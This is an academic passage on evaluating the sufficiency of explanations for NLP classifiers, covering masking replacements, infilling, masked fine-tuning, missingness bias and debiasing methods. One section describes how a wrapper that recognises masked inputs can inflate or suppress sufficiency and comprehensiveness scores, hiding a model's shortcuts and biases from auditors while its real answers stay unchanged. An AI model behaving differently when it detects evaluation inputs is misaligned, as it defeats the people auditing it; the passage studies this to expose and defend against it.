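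Infilling regularly scored more than 10 points below the best method, which is surprising because it is the only replacement designed to look natural. The experiment probably exaggerates the gap. For the other four methods, the researchers hid words at random ten times per input and took the majority prediction, but infilling was so slow that they ran it only once per input. Accuracy is also a questionable measure here. If infilling puts "dull" into a favourable review, the classifier may label the new sentence correctly and still be marked wrong against the original label.

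### Hiding part of each word

Another response is to avoid removing whole words. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. Given an explanation tool's importance score aᵢ for word i, between 0 and 1, soft sufficiency keeps each number in that word's list with probability aᵢ and sets it to zero otherwise:

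x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each element of eᵢ is 1 with probability aᵢ and 0 otherwise

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying element by element. Most of an important word is kept, and most of an unimportant one is removed. The rest of the calculation is the same as for the normalised score described earlier.

Zhao and Aletras compared the soft and hard versions by pairing importance scores from real explanation tools with random ones and counting how often each measure rated the real ones higher. Across five tools and four datasets, soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time and ordinary sufficiency 34.9%. Both rates are below the 50% expected by chance, which is weak support for either measure even if ties may explain some of the shortfall. Ties occur because the formula gives the same top score to any altered input on which the model is at least as confident as on the full one.

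*Noiser* (2025) uses the soft measures to evaluate explanations of large language models, adding soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness into a single score. Dhaini and colleagues report them alongside the ordinary versions because of the out-of-distribution problem. However, the soft measures add nothing new when testing a suspected shortcut. To keep "not" and hide everything else, the researcher gives "not" an importance of 1 and every other word an importance of 0. With those values, soft sufficiency is the same as ordinary sufficiency with zero vectors, one of the weaker replacements in the comparison above.

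### Training the model on inputs with hidden words

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on altered inputs so that these inputs fall within its training distribution. In their method, called counterfactual training, each example in a batch appears twice with the same label, once in full and once with a random 50% to 95% of its words hidden.

This made the models much more robust, raising accuracy on inputs with hidden words by up to 22.9 points. The choice of replacement then made little difference. With 80% of the words hidden, the attention mask still beat the zero vector, but only by 2.23 points. The tests used BERT and SNLI, and left out infilling because it would have made training too slow.

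They then calculated sufficiency gaps on SNLI, SST-2 and four other datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), FEVER (checking claims against documents), MultiRC (reading comprehension questions that draw on several sentences) and Evidence Inference (the results of medical trials). For these four, where each input pairs a document with a question or claim, they hid words only in the document. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, for the words that LIME ranked highest, along with test accuracy. A smaller gap means higher sufficiency.

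| Dataset | Gap, standard model | Gap, after counterfactual training | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, after counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 20.00 | 27.08 | 85.84 | 85.08 |
| SST-2 | 1.98 | 5.92 | 92.89 | 92.43 |
| BoolQ | 2.15 | −1.56 | 74.16 | 73.76 |
| FEVER | −0.24 | 0.39 | 89.66 | 89.72 |
| MultiRC | −5.20 | −5.90 | 68.96 | 67.76 |
| Evidence Inference | −16.07 | −14.92 | 58.81 | 57.35 |

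Accuracy falls by 0.7 points on average. The gap grew clearly on SNLI and SST-2 and shrank on BoolQ, while the changes on the other three datasets were within the margin of error. So masking a standard model overstated sufficiency on the two datasets of short texts, but it doesn't always do so. Comprehensiveness changed more consistently. With LIME, it fell on all six datasets, for instance from 52.02 to 36.25 on BoolQ, so the standard models had made the hidden words look more necessary.

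On SNLI, the gap grew by more with a cruder method, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best-scoring set. This method brought the average gap for standard models down to −1.54, so they were slightly more confident on the best fragment than on the whole pair of sentences. After counterfactual training, the gap was 15.38. Hase and colleagues suggest that fragments that push the model's confidence to one extreme are easier to find when inputs are unfamiliar. If they are right, the searches in the previous section have the same weakness, because they too try many fragments of each input and keep one that works.

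Their own argument limits what this comparison can show, because the two columns of gaps describe different models, and one of them was trained to make less confident predictions when it receives only a few words. The difference between the columns measures how much this training changes the score, not how much of the standard model's score was an artefact.

### Letting a language model fill the gaps

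Infilling leaves the classifier alone and tries to make the input look normal. BERT's original training task was to predict masked words from the words around them, so it can propose substitutes for any hidden word. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, used it to measure how important single words are. In place of one altered sentence they take an average over many, weighting each candidate word by how likely BERT considers it:

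p(class | word i hidden) = Σ p(w | other words) × p(class | sentence with w at position i)

The sum runs over candidate words w. The first factor comes from BERT and the second from the classifier under test. BERT's vocabulary has over 30,000 entries, so Kim and colleagues skip candidates with a likelihood below 0.00001 and rescale the rest.

One of their examples is the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, as though the comma carried sentiment. Infilling instead averages over possible replacements, weighted by the likelihood BERT gives each one. Replacing the comma with "a" leaves the probability at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" cuts the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average. The comma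 therefore gets almost no importance, which seems right. Across 500 sentences, words that people had tagged as neutral received an average importance of 0.053 with infilling and 0.175 with zeros.

Hiding one word measures something like necessity. For sufficiency the formula has to cover every word outside the phrase at once:

p(class | phrase) = Σ p(context | phrase) × p(class | phrase in that context)

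There are too many possible contexts to list, so in practice researchers sample a few. Hase and colleagues sampled ten per input and found that larger samples, up to 100, were no better. The quality of the text is a bigger concern. Kim and colleagues stopped their evaluation after replacing 20% of the words, because BERT is trained with only part of each sentence masked and its predictions may get worse when more is missing. This problem could be greater in a test of whether "not" is sufficient, since nearly all of the input is hidden.

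### When the filler restores the context

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a deeper problem. In the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", hiding "hot" achieves little because BERT puts it back with a probability of 0.9997. The original sentence then makes up almost all of the average, so the prediction hardly changes and "hot" gets an importance near zero, whatever the classifier. When Pham and colleagues randomized the weights of the classifier's last layer three times, the importance of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero each time, so these scores weren't measuring the classifier.

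BERT's top suggestion for a hidden word was often the word itself (49% of the time on film reviews, 60% on SNLI and 65% on MultiRC). In those cases, it gave the word an average probability of at least 0.81.

In a necessity test, restoring the hidden word makes it look unimportant. A sufficiency test is meant to remove the context around a phrase, so if the filler restores that context, the prediction can survive because of words outside the phrase, and the phrase looks more sufficient than it is.

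The filler need not recover the exact words to do this. Suppose a review classifier ignores directors' names completely and responds only to genuine praise and complaint. It gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for praise and 0.05 for complaint. We keep "Spielberg", hide the rest of a favourable review and ask a language model to fill the gaps. The filler learned from text in which people mostly praise Spielberg, so say it writes praise 80% of the time. The average probability of "positive" is then

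0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

With a filler that wrote praise and complaint equally often, the score would be 0.50. These numbers are invented, but in any such test a shortcut in the filler can be mistaken for one in the classifier. Anyone testing for shortcuts should expect this, because fillers learn from human writing, which is also the source of many shortcuts. Training the filler only on neutral text reduces the problem, and researchers have done this when testing hate speech classifiers. Another check is to run the same test with other directors' names and read some of what the filler writes.

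Pham and colleagues also showed that a measure tends to give better scores to explanations that replace words the same way it does. They removed the highest-ranked words of SST-2 sentences step by step and recorded the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where lower is better. When they deleted the words, explanations based on deletion scored 0.4241 and those based on infilling scored 0.4732. When they had BERT replace the words instead, infilling did better, scoring 0.4922 to deletion's 0.5065. Kim and colleagues had used only the second kind of measure when they reported that infilling was better. Pham and colleagues expect the same bias in sufficiency scores, though they tested only measures that remove important words. The bias would affect anyone who uses masking both to find a phrase and to score it.

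The same study found some benefit from infilling when many words were deleted. Deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 points, so there was little damage to repair. LIME deletes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Filling those gaps with BERT improved LIME's rankings slightly but consistently in tests that retrained the classifier without the top-ranked words, although the rankings did not agree any better with human judgment. A sufficiency test also hides many words, so it is closer to the case where infilling helped, but the infilling model is also least constrained in the context it generates when many words are hidden.

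### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, also train on inputs with hidden words, and add a test of whether the training worked. During fine-tuning, the stage that adapts a pretrained model to a task, they leave half of each batch intact. For each example in the other half, they pick a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its words. Hase and colleagues had used a few fixed rates. A continuous range suits sufficiency better, because keeping only a short phrase from a long text may mean hiding 99% of it.

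They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 datasets and report no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The models needed somewhat longer training, up to about twice as long, and some runs of the larger model failed to converge on artificial reasoning tasks.

Two checks test whether masked inputs had become familiar to the models. The simpler one masks every word, leaving only the length of the input, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse, which is good evidence that masked inputs confuse them. Models with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level.

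The second check, a statistical test called MaSF, records how the network's internal values are distributed for validation examples masked in the same way as the training data. For each new masked input, it then calculates how likely such extreme values would be if the input came from the same distribution. Madsen and colleagues combine these probabilities over a whole dataset and treat a result below 0.05 as a sign that some inputs are out of distribution. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. The ordinary model also passed on BoolQ, perhaps because fine-tuning on just 7,542 examples had not erased what it learned about mask tokens in pretraining.

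Madsen and colleagues point out that passing the test doesn't prove there is no problem, only that the test didn't find one. The test also gave a few apparent false alarms. On one reasoning task, it flagged fully masked inputs as strange even though the model's accuracy on them was what it should have been. The two checks together are more convincing than either alone.

After training the model on inputs with masked words, the researchers masked words from most to least important, as ranked by each explanation method, and measured how quickly performance fell. Methods that work by masking words were consistently the most accurate. This experiment tests necessity, but the training suits tests of sufficiency equally well because it includes inputs with almost every word masked.

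Like Haraguchi and colleagues' search, the method needs a model with a mask token. For models without one, Madsen and colleagues suggest adding it through further training, or telling an instruction-following model that some of the text is redacted. They tested neither option in this work.

### Which model the score describes

Retraining a model before measuring it can mean measuring a different model from the one in question. An older approach deletes the supposedly important words from the training data, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much worse it does. It has this problem because the new model exists only for the evaluation. Madsen and colleagues argue that masked fine-tuning avoids the problem because it replaces ordinary fine-tuning, so the model they measure is the one a developer would deploy. Developers have little reason not to use it, since it doesn't reduce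 accuracy.

This is a good answer for someone about to build a classifier, but it doesn't help an auditor examining a model that is already in use.

Masked fine-tuning and counterfactual training also make shortcuts harder to find, because both train the model to predict the original label from fragments. Suppose "never" is the only visible word in a masked example, and 60% of the training pairs that contain "never" are contradictions. The model's best prediction is then contradiction with a probability of about 0.60. Hase and colleagues defend keeping the label on these grounds, arguing that an ideal model would weigh whatever evidence remains visible. But the output for "never" alone then mostly reproduces a correlation in the dataset, and even a model that reads the premise carefully whenever it has one would give the same 0.60.

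When a researcher hides the context, the output of a model that hasn't been trained on fragments is partly arbitrary. Training the model on fragments teaches it to report statistics of the training data, so its output partly reflects those instead. Neither output quite shows whether the model relies on "never" when it can also read the premise. The training could even reintroduce a shortcut if a developer first debiased the model and then fine-tuned it on fragments of the original data. Putting the phrase into other real sentences avoids these problems, provided the results are compared with the correct labels.

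### Fixed, random and worst-case contexts

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) sort these tests by what they require of the context. Here x is the input, S is the phrase and z is whatever replaces the rest of the input.

- S is a baseline sufficient reason if the model predicts the same class when one fixed z, such as a row of mask tokens, replaces the context.
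- S is a probabilistic sufficient reason if the model predicts the same class with a probability of at least 1 − δ when z comes at random from a chosen distribution. The researcher picks δ, the tolerated rate of failure.
- S is a robust sufficient reason if the model predicts the same class for every z in a chosen range.

The ERASER formula is a graded version of the first definition, since it measures how much confidence the model loses, whereas the definition requires only that the predicted class stay the same. Infilling falls under the second definition. Bassan and colleagues tested the third only on images, where the range consists of small changes to the pixels outside S. Words have no equally natural small change. If the range included every possible sentence, hardly any phrase in NLI would count as sufficient, and one that did would be alarming, because no premise could change the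 model's answer.

They trained networks with a second output that selects a sufficient set of words for each prediction. The training penalises sets that are large or that fail to preserve the prediction when the rest of the input changes. They trained one BERT model with mask tokens in place of the other words, and another with words drawn at random. They then tested each model's sets with both replacements, on SNLI and on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews. The table shows how often the prediction stayed the same.

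| Dataset | Context during training | Average share of words marked | Same prediction with mask tokens | Same prediction with random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Mask tokens | 39% | 95.88% | 44.81% |
| SNLI | Random words | 53.69% | 93.12% | 95.35% |
| IMDB | Mask tokens | 28.96% | 98.05% | 75.7% |
| IMDB | Random words | 49.7% | 77.7% | 95.67% |

A set of words that is sufficient when mask tokens replace the hidden words may not be sufficient when random words replace them, and the reverse is also true. On SNLI, sets that were almost always sufficient with mask tokens failed more than half the time with random words. On IMDB, sets that remained sufficient with random words failed with mask tokens in more than a fifth of cases, even though they contained about half of each review.

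Each row describes a different model as well as a different kind of set, so the failures may partly reflect how each model was trained. The random words were also drawn without regard to grammar, so the resulting jumble is itself out of distribution. Even so, calling a phrase "sufficient" is incomplete without specifying what surrounds it. Bassan and colleagues conclude that no single definition fully captures how a model behaves.

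### Missingness bias

Recent work has looked at one particular way in which hidden words distort predictions. A model may drift towards one class as more of the input disappears, whatever the remaining words are. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure this by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without hidden words:

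missingness bias = Σ aₖ ln(aₖ / bₖ)

where aₖ is the share of altered inputs that the model assigns to class k, and bₖ is the share of full inputs. The result is 0 if the shares are identical. Suppose an NLI model predicts each of the three labels equally often on full pairs but, with half the words masked, predicts contradiction 80% of the time and the other two labels 10% each. Its missingness bias is about 0.46. On such a model nearly any word would look sufficient for contradiction and hardly any for entailment. It is the same trap as the personal-attack classifier that defaulted to "no attack", now measured over a whole dataset.

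Their remedy, MCal, adjusts the model's raw class scores z to Wz + b and leaves the model itself unchanged. It chooses W and b so that the adjusted prediction on an altered input matches the model's prediction on the full input as often as possible. With three classes, there are only 12 numbers to fit. Because the drift depends on how much is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of hidden words.

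The tests of MCal covered medical images, tables and text. The text tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions, with up to 90% of the words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". Retraining the model on altered inputs still left a bias of 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on the other, so the success of masked fine-tuning with RoBERTa may not carry over to models of this kind. MCal reduced the bias across all three types of data and often did better than retraining, which suggests that much of the bias is in the final scores and is easy to remove.

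The evidence is weaker for sufficiency tests. Sridhar and colleagues report that explanations scored better on sufficiency after the correction, but they show this only for brain scans. Their measure of missingness bias uses only totals, so a model that guessed at random in the right proportions would show no bias, even though its predictions on fragments would mean nothing. MCal also requires the model's raw scores, which companies that sell access to language models don't always provide.

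### What to report with a score

A sufficiency score can depend heavily on what replaces the hidden words, so it should come with an exact description of the replacement. "We removed the other words" could mean deleting them, masking them or switching off attention to them. The description should also state which parts of the input were never hidden, because keeping the premise visible in an NLI test, or the question in a reading test, makes it much easier for the phrase to score as sufficient. If a language model filled the gaps, readers need to know which one, how many fillings it produced and how often it restored the original words, preferably with a few samples.

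The report should also say whether the model saw inputs with hidden words in training, and how much the score varies between random seeds. It should include scores for the fully hidden input and for random words of the same length as the phrase, which show how much of the result has nothing to do with the phrase. It should also include results for at least one other replacement, ideally real text, because a phrase that is sufficient only when surrounded by mask tokens may never decide a prediction in use.

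A report on "not" might read as follows, with invented numbers. "We took 400 SNLI pairs that the model labels as contradictions and masked every word of both sentences except 'not'. The model still predicted contradiction for 71% of them, averaged over five training seeds. It did so for 38% when we masked everything and for 45% when we kept a random word instead. When we placed 'not' in other real pairs, it predicted contradiction for 52%, and 47% of those pairs were contradictions." On its own, the 71% suggests a strong shortcut, but the 52% is only five points above the share of true contradictions, which suggests a much weaker one.

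## When a sufficiency score becomes a target

Choosing the replacement carefully helps only if the model handles masked text the same way as ordinary text. A developer who wants a better score can train a model to recognise masked inputs and respond to them differently, without changing its answers to users. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start to optimise for it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) applies the law to leaderboards for explanations.

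In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built such a model to find out how far they could raise ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without improving any explanation.

### A wrapper that recognises masked text

The method starts with an ordinary classifier and an explanation tool that picks a phrase from each input. Hsia and colleagues add a wrapper around the two:

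1. For every training example, they make two extra versions, one containing only the phrase and one with the phrase deleted. They label each version with its type and with the class that the classifier predicted for the full text.
2. They train a second network, the case detector, to recognise these labels. With two classes there are five cases: original text, phrase only (for either class) and phrase deleted (for either class).
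3. When a new input arrives, the detector decides which case it belongs to. Original text goes to the classifier as usual. For a phrase alone, the wrapper ignores the classifier and gives the class a probability of 1. For text with the phrase deleted, it gives the class a probability of 0.

Their own illustration is a short film review that the classifier rates as positive.

| What the model receives | Probability of "positive", classifier alone | Probability of "positive", with the wrapper |
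|---|---|---|
| "I like this movie. The acting is great." | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "like acting is great" | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| "I this movie. The" | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of the sufficiency gap so that a higher score is better. In this example, sufficiency rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7. The whole review still gets "positive" at 0.7, with the same words highlighted.

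### Why the two scores cannot add up to more than 1

Write c for the model's confidence on the full input. With the sign reversed, the two measures are

sufficiency = p(phrase only) − c

comprehensiveness = c − p(phrase hidden)

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so sufficiency lies between −c and 1 − c, and comprehensiveness between c − 1 and c. A confident model therefore has little room to score well on sufficiency and a lot of room on comprehensiveness. Adding the two lines gives

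sufficiency + comprehensiveness = p(phrase only) − p(phrase hidden)

The right-hand side is one probability minus another, so it lies between −1 and 1. It equals 1 only if the model gives the class probability 1 on the phrase alone and probability 0 when the phrase is missing. A wrapper with a perfect detector meets both conditions on every input, scoring 1 − c on sufficiency and c on comprehensiveness.

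The derivation also shows that c, the model's confidence on the full text, cancels out of the sum. The full text affects the sum only by determining which class and phrase to score. Adding the two measures therefore scores the model entirely on inputs that no user would send. Sufficiency alone does depend on c, but the number subtracted from c still comes from a fragment.

### How far the scores rose

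Hsia and colleagues used five of the ERASER datasets: film reviews, BoolQ, Evidence Inference, MultiRC and FEVER. Both the classifier and the detector were BERT models. The phrase was the 10% of words ranked highest by attention weights, integrated gradients or LIME, with randomly chosen words for comparison. Each pairing of classifier and attribution method needed its own detector.

| Dataset | Explanation tool | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sufficiency before | After |
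|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Film reviews | Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ | Attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| BoolQ | Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Comprehensiveness rose greatly. Sufficiency rose by about 0.2 on BoolQ but hardly at all on film reviews. Hsia and colleagues explain that the film-review classifier was already very confident when it saw the phrase alone, so its confidence had little room to rise. They report an average sufficiency gain of 0.05 for film reviews, but nearly all of that comes from the random words. The random-word results are identical on film reviews and BoolQ in every score, which looks like a copying error. Without those results, the average gain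 is under 0.01.

The wrapper did not get a perfect score because the detector made mistakes. The detector's accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 99.8% and was highest for LIME on BoolQ, where the two scores added up to 1.00 after rounding. On the other three datasets, the sum of the two scores rose for every explanation tool.

If the random-word results are right for film reviews, wrapping raised the sum for random words to 0.77. LIME, an explanation tool, scored 0.37 without the wrapper, so wrapped words chosen without looking at the model scored higher.

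The predictions on ordinary text were nearly the same as before. In the published version of the paper, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) report that the detector recognised 99% of original inputs. The classifier's F1 did not change on film reviews or BoolQ, and fell by at most 1.5 points on the other datasets. The explanations may also change if someone runs LIME on the wrapped model from outside. LIME works by querying a model with words removed, and the detector might misclassify some of those queries as test inputs.

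### Same answers, different scores

In shortcut testing, a developer whose model relies on "not" would be tempted to lower the sufficiency score of "not". Lowering the score is easier than what Hsia and colleagues did, because the detector only has to check whether most of the text is missing.

The model in the first worked example gave "contradiction" a probability of 0.92 on the full input, 0.80 on "not" alone and 0.35 on fully masked text. A developer could add a wrapper that gives each of the three labels a probability of 0.33 whenever it detects mostly masked text. The sufficiency gap would grow from 0.12 to 0.59, and the normalised score would fall from 0.79 to 0. Judged by either measure, the shortcut would seem to be gone, but the model would label every real sentence pair as before, including those it gets wrong because of "not". Hsia and colleagues warn that such a scheme could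 conceal a model's biases, and they cite an earlier wrapper that hid a classifier's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME.

Deliberate cheating is probably rare in research, but models can differ on masked text without anyone intending it. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four models of similar size on six datasets and measured the sufficiency gap for words that people had marked as evidence or that followed from existing annotations. Overall, the gap was positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, a newer relative. On a version of SNLI with marked words, BERT's gap was very different from those of the other three models. BERT may use more of the context, or the models may just react differently to ungrammatical fragments. The gap doesn't show which explanation is right.

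*Normalized AOPC* offers a partial remedy by rescaling each model's score using the lowest and highest values that any ranking of the words could produce. On the same short Yelp reviews, the highest value averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is near the maximum for the first but low for the second. Rescaling can considerably change how models rank on sufficiency. The rank correlation between the original and rescaled orderings was 0.47 on longer Yelp reviews and 0.43 on SST-2, but 1.0, meaning no change, on SNLI. The paper recommends rescaling even when two models differ only in their random seed.

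However, the highest and lowest values also come from masked inputs, so rescaling cannot tie the score to the model's behaviour on ordinary text. If a model gives the same output for all masked text, as the crude wrapper above does, its highest and lowest values are equal and the rescaled score is undefined. Rescaling would therefore reveal that wrapper, but not one that varied its outputs slightly.

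Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when the altered inputs look natural. A better defence is therefore to place "not" in complete sentences written by people, which a detector cannot distinguish from ordinary inputs. Training the classifier on masked text, as in counterfactual training or masked fine-tuning, does not solve the problem, because a detector can still spot the mask tokens.

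### DBR, a debiasing method that uses masks

Some developers train on masked text for a good reason. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) do so in *DBR* (divergence-based regularization) to make a model less dependent on shortcut words, so that hiding one should not change the prediction much.

DBR first picks out the likely shortcut words in each training example. A small model then tries to predict the label from those words alone, which gives an estimate of how far the example can be solved by shortcut. Next, DBR masks the shortcut words softly, instead of treating masking as all or nothing. The main model reads both the original and the masked text, and the training penalises it for giving different predictions. In outline:

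loss = classification loss + λ × D(prediction on original text, prediction on masked text)

The classification loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets how much that distance counts.

In this example, a pair is labelled "contradiction" and its hypothesis contains "not". D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice that has the same formula as the missingness bias in the previous section, and λ is 1. The probabilities are invented and listed in the order contradiction, neutral, entailment.

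| | Original text | "not" masked | Classification loss | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies heavily on "not" | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Relies on it less | 0.70, 0.18, 0.12 | 0.60, 0.24, 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

Training without the penalty would favour the first model because it is more confident in the correct label, but adding the penalty gives the second model a much lower total loss. The method therefore trains the model to depend less on one word, even if this makes it somewhat less confident.

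Like erasing a feature, this penalty works better for "Spielberg" than for "not", because a strong one would teach the model to ignore "not", which it should use.

The small model's accuracy is also suspicious. It predicts the label with 97.25% accuracy from three words per example, whereas Gururangan and colleagues' classifier achieved 67.0% on SNLI with whole hypotheses. DBR uses the correct label when it chooses the three words, so the choice itself can reveal the label. For example, a hypothesis might contain both "not", which is common in contradictions, and "outdoors", which is common in entailments. DBR could then select "not" when the label is contradiction and "outdoors" when it is entailment.

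Hsia and colleagues showed this kind of leak in a separate experiment on film reviews. They chose words by how much more often each appeared with the predicted label than with the other label, without running the classifier again. A lookup table could then recover the predicted label from a single chosen word every time. EVAL-X, a test meant to detect explanations that merely encode a label, uses a separate model trained on randomly masked text. Given ten of the chosen words, that model got 83.7% of the labels right, close enough to the original classifier's 92.5% for the explanations to pass. DBR's small model may therefore greatly overestimate how many examples a real shortcut would solve. DBR could still work if the errors affect most examples about equally.

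Li and colleagues tested DBR on three language understanding tasks and report better results on data from unfamiliar sources, with little loss on familiar data. They also claim that it beats every other method on HANS, but in their own results it practically ties with the strongest competitor, at 68.6 and 68.7. They don't report how much the scores vary between random seeds, so we can't tell from a difference of 0.1 points which method is better.

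### Can a masking test judge a model trained with masks?

Li and colleagues did not evaluate DBR with a masking test. Someone comparing debiasing methods by sufficiency or comprehensiveness would use one, and would face a different problem with each measure.

The comprehensiveness of the shortcut words is the drop in confidence when they are masked, which is almost exactly what DBR's penalty reduces. A low score would show that the training achieved its objective, but not that the model reads ordinary text better. The penalty can also fall while the model still relies on the shortcut. In "The differential will [blank] grow", a model that learned to fill in blanks during pretraining may guess "not" from the surrounding words, and its predictions on the masked and unmasked sentences would then agree.

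Sufficiency is less circular, because the main model never classifies shortcut words alone during DBR. But the main model, unlike the ordinary model, has seen masks in training. Counterfactual training, which did not target any shortcut, widened the average gap on SNLI by about seven points. If DBR widened the gap for "not" by as much, familiarity with masks could be the cause.

A third model can serve as a control to separate the two effects. It would be trained like the DBR model, with the same penalty and amount of masking, but with random words masked instead of shortcut words. If "not" is less sufficient for the DBR model than for the control, the choice of masked words caused the difference. The control would make a masking comparison much fairer, though the comparison would still measure behaviour only on masked text.

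Switching to another masking measure does not provide an independent check. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so they are not interchangeable. A wrapper can also manipulate both measures.

Research on chain-of-thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, gives some idea of how far an improvement in one measure carries over to others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to score better on measures of whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Four of these measures alter the reasoning and record how the answer changes. When a model was trained on one of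 these four, its score on another of the four improved in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. Improvements often carried over, but a researcher who looked only at the measure used in training would have overestimated them.

An independent check needs a criterion that doesn't involve masks. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) validates its masking measures on questions where adding a hint changed the model's answer. The model's ordinary behaviour shows that the hint mattered in those cases, so the researchers can check whether the measures show this too.

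For a debiasing method, the equivalent is accuracy on unmasked text where the shortcut points to the wrong label. HANS has such text, but it tests word overlap, whereas DBR masks particular words. A more direct test would compare the ordinary model, the random-masking control and DBR, with several seeds each, on sentence pairs that contain "not" but are not contradictions. It should also include pairs where "not" does create a contradiction, because a model that ignores the word would do well on the first set and badly on the second. MNLI has too few examples of "not" with entailment to spare many for testing, so people would probably have to write new ones. Nobody should use those pairs to choose λ or any other training setting.

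## Group names in hate speech classifiers

Checking a sufficiency score independently requires unmasked sentences in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Such sentences already exist for hate speech classifiers, and Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) used them in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* to test whether sufficiency predicts actual errors. The suspected shortcut is a group's name. Hateful posts often name Muslims or women, so a classifier can learn to flag the name itself, and will then flag harmless posts about the same people.

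Their example is the sentence "I hate women". For a good classifier, "women" should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful. It should also have fairly high necessity, because hate speech must target a group of people, and replacing "women" with "oranges" removes that target.

### Two definitions

Balkır and colleagues take their definitions from *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021). Earlier work of this kind used tables of data, where changing a feature just means swapping one value for another. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), for instance, measures sufficiency by fixing one value and letting the others vary. Words are harder to change because the replacement has to fit the sentence.

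Suppose the classifier calls a sentence hateful, and we want to score the word "women" in it. The definitions use other texts similar to that sentence:

necessity = P(the label changes to "not hateful" when another word replaces "women", given that the text contains "women" and the classifier calls it hateful)

sufficiency = P(the label changes to "hateful" when "women" replaces another word, given that the text lacks "women" and the classifier calls it not hateful)

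By this definition, sufficiency is an insertion test, which checks whether adding "women" to an unflagged text is enough to make the classifier flag it.

### Rewriting the rest of the sentence

Finding enough texts that meet these conditions for every word would take too much computation. Balkır and colleagues estimate sufficiency in a cheaper way:

1. Mask a random subset of the other words. Adjacent masked words form a single gap.
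2. Have a language model fill each gap with one to seven tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. Run the classifier on the new sentence.
4. Repeat this about 100 times per word, and take a weighted share of the sentences that the classifier still calls hateful. For a sentence of n words with k of them changed, the weight is 1/(n − k).

The weight divides the credit among the original words that remain. If only "women" remains, it gets all of it.

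The table applies this to "I hate women", with one invented filling for each subset. The "careful" classifier uses the whole sentence, while the other two each flag any sentence containing a particular word.

| New sentence | Weight | Careful classifier | Flags "women" | Flags "hate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [We] hate women | 1/2 | hateful | hateful | hateful |
| I [work with] women | 1/2 | not hateful | hateful | not hateful |
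| [A group of] women | 1 | not hateful | hateful | not hateful |
| **Sufficiency of "women"** | | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Even the careful classifier scores above zero, because one of the new sentences still contains "hate" as well as "women". We can therefore learn little from a score without comparing it with the score for another group or classifier.

Estimating necessity involves masking the word every time, along with a random subset of the other words, and counting how often the label changes. The weight is then 1/k. In this example, "women" would have a necessity of 1 for both the careful classifier and the one that flags "women", so only sufficiency distinguishes the two.

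### Why the filler learns from neutral text

The filler is a version of GPT-2, an early language model, adapted to fill gaps. Balkır and colleagues preferred it to BERT because BERT too often restores the hidden word. They trained it on 130,430 comments and posts that annotators had labelled as neutral, drawn from Wikipedia, Twitter, Reddit and news sites.

As in the earlier "Spielberg" example, a filler's associations can make a name look sufficient. A filler trained on everything would sometimes generate abuse around "Muslims", which a good classifier would flag as hateful. If the fillings are neutral, a hateful label is more likely to come from the name.

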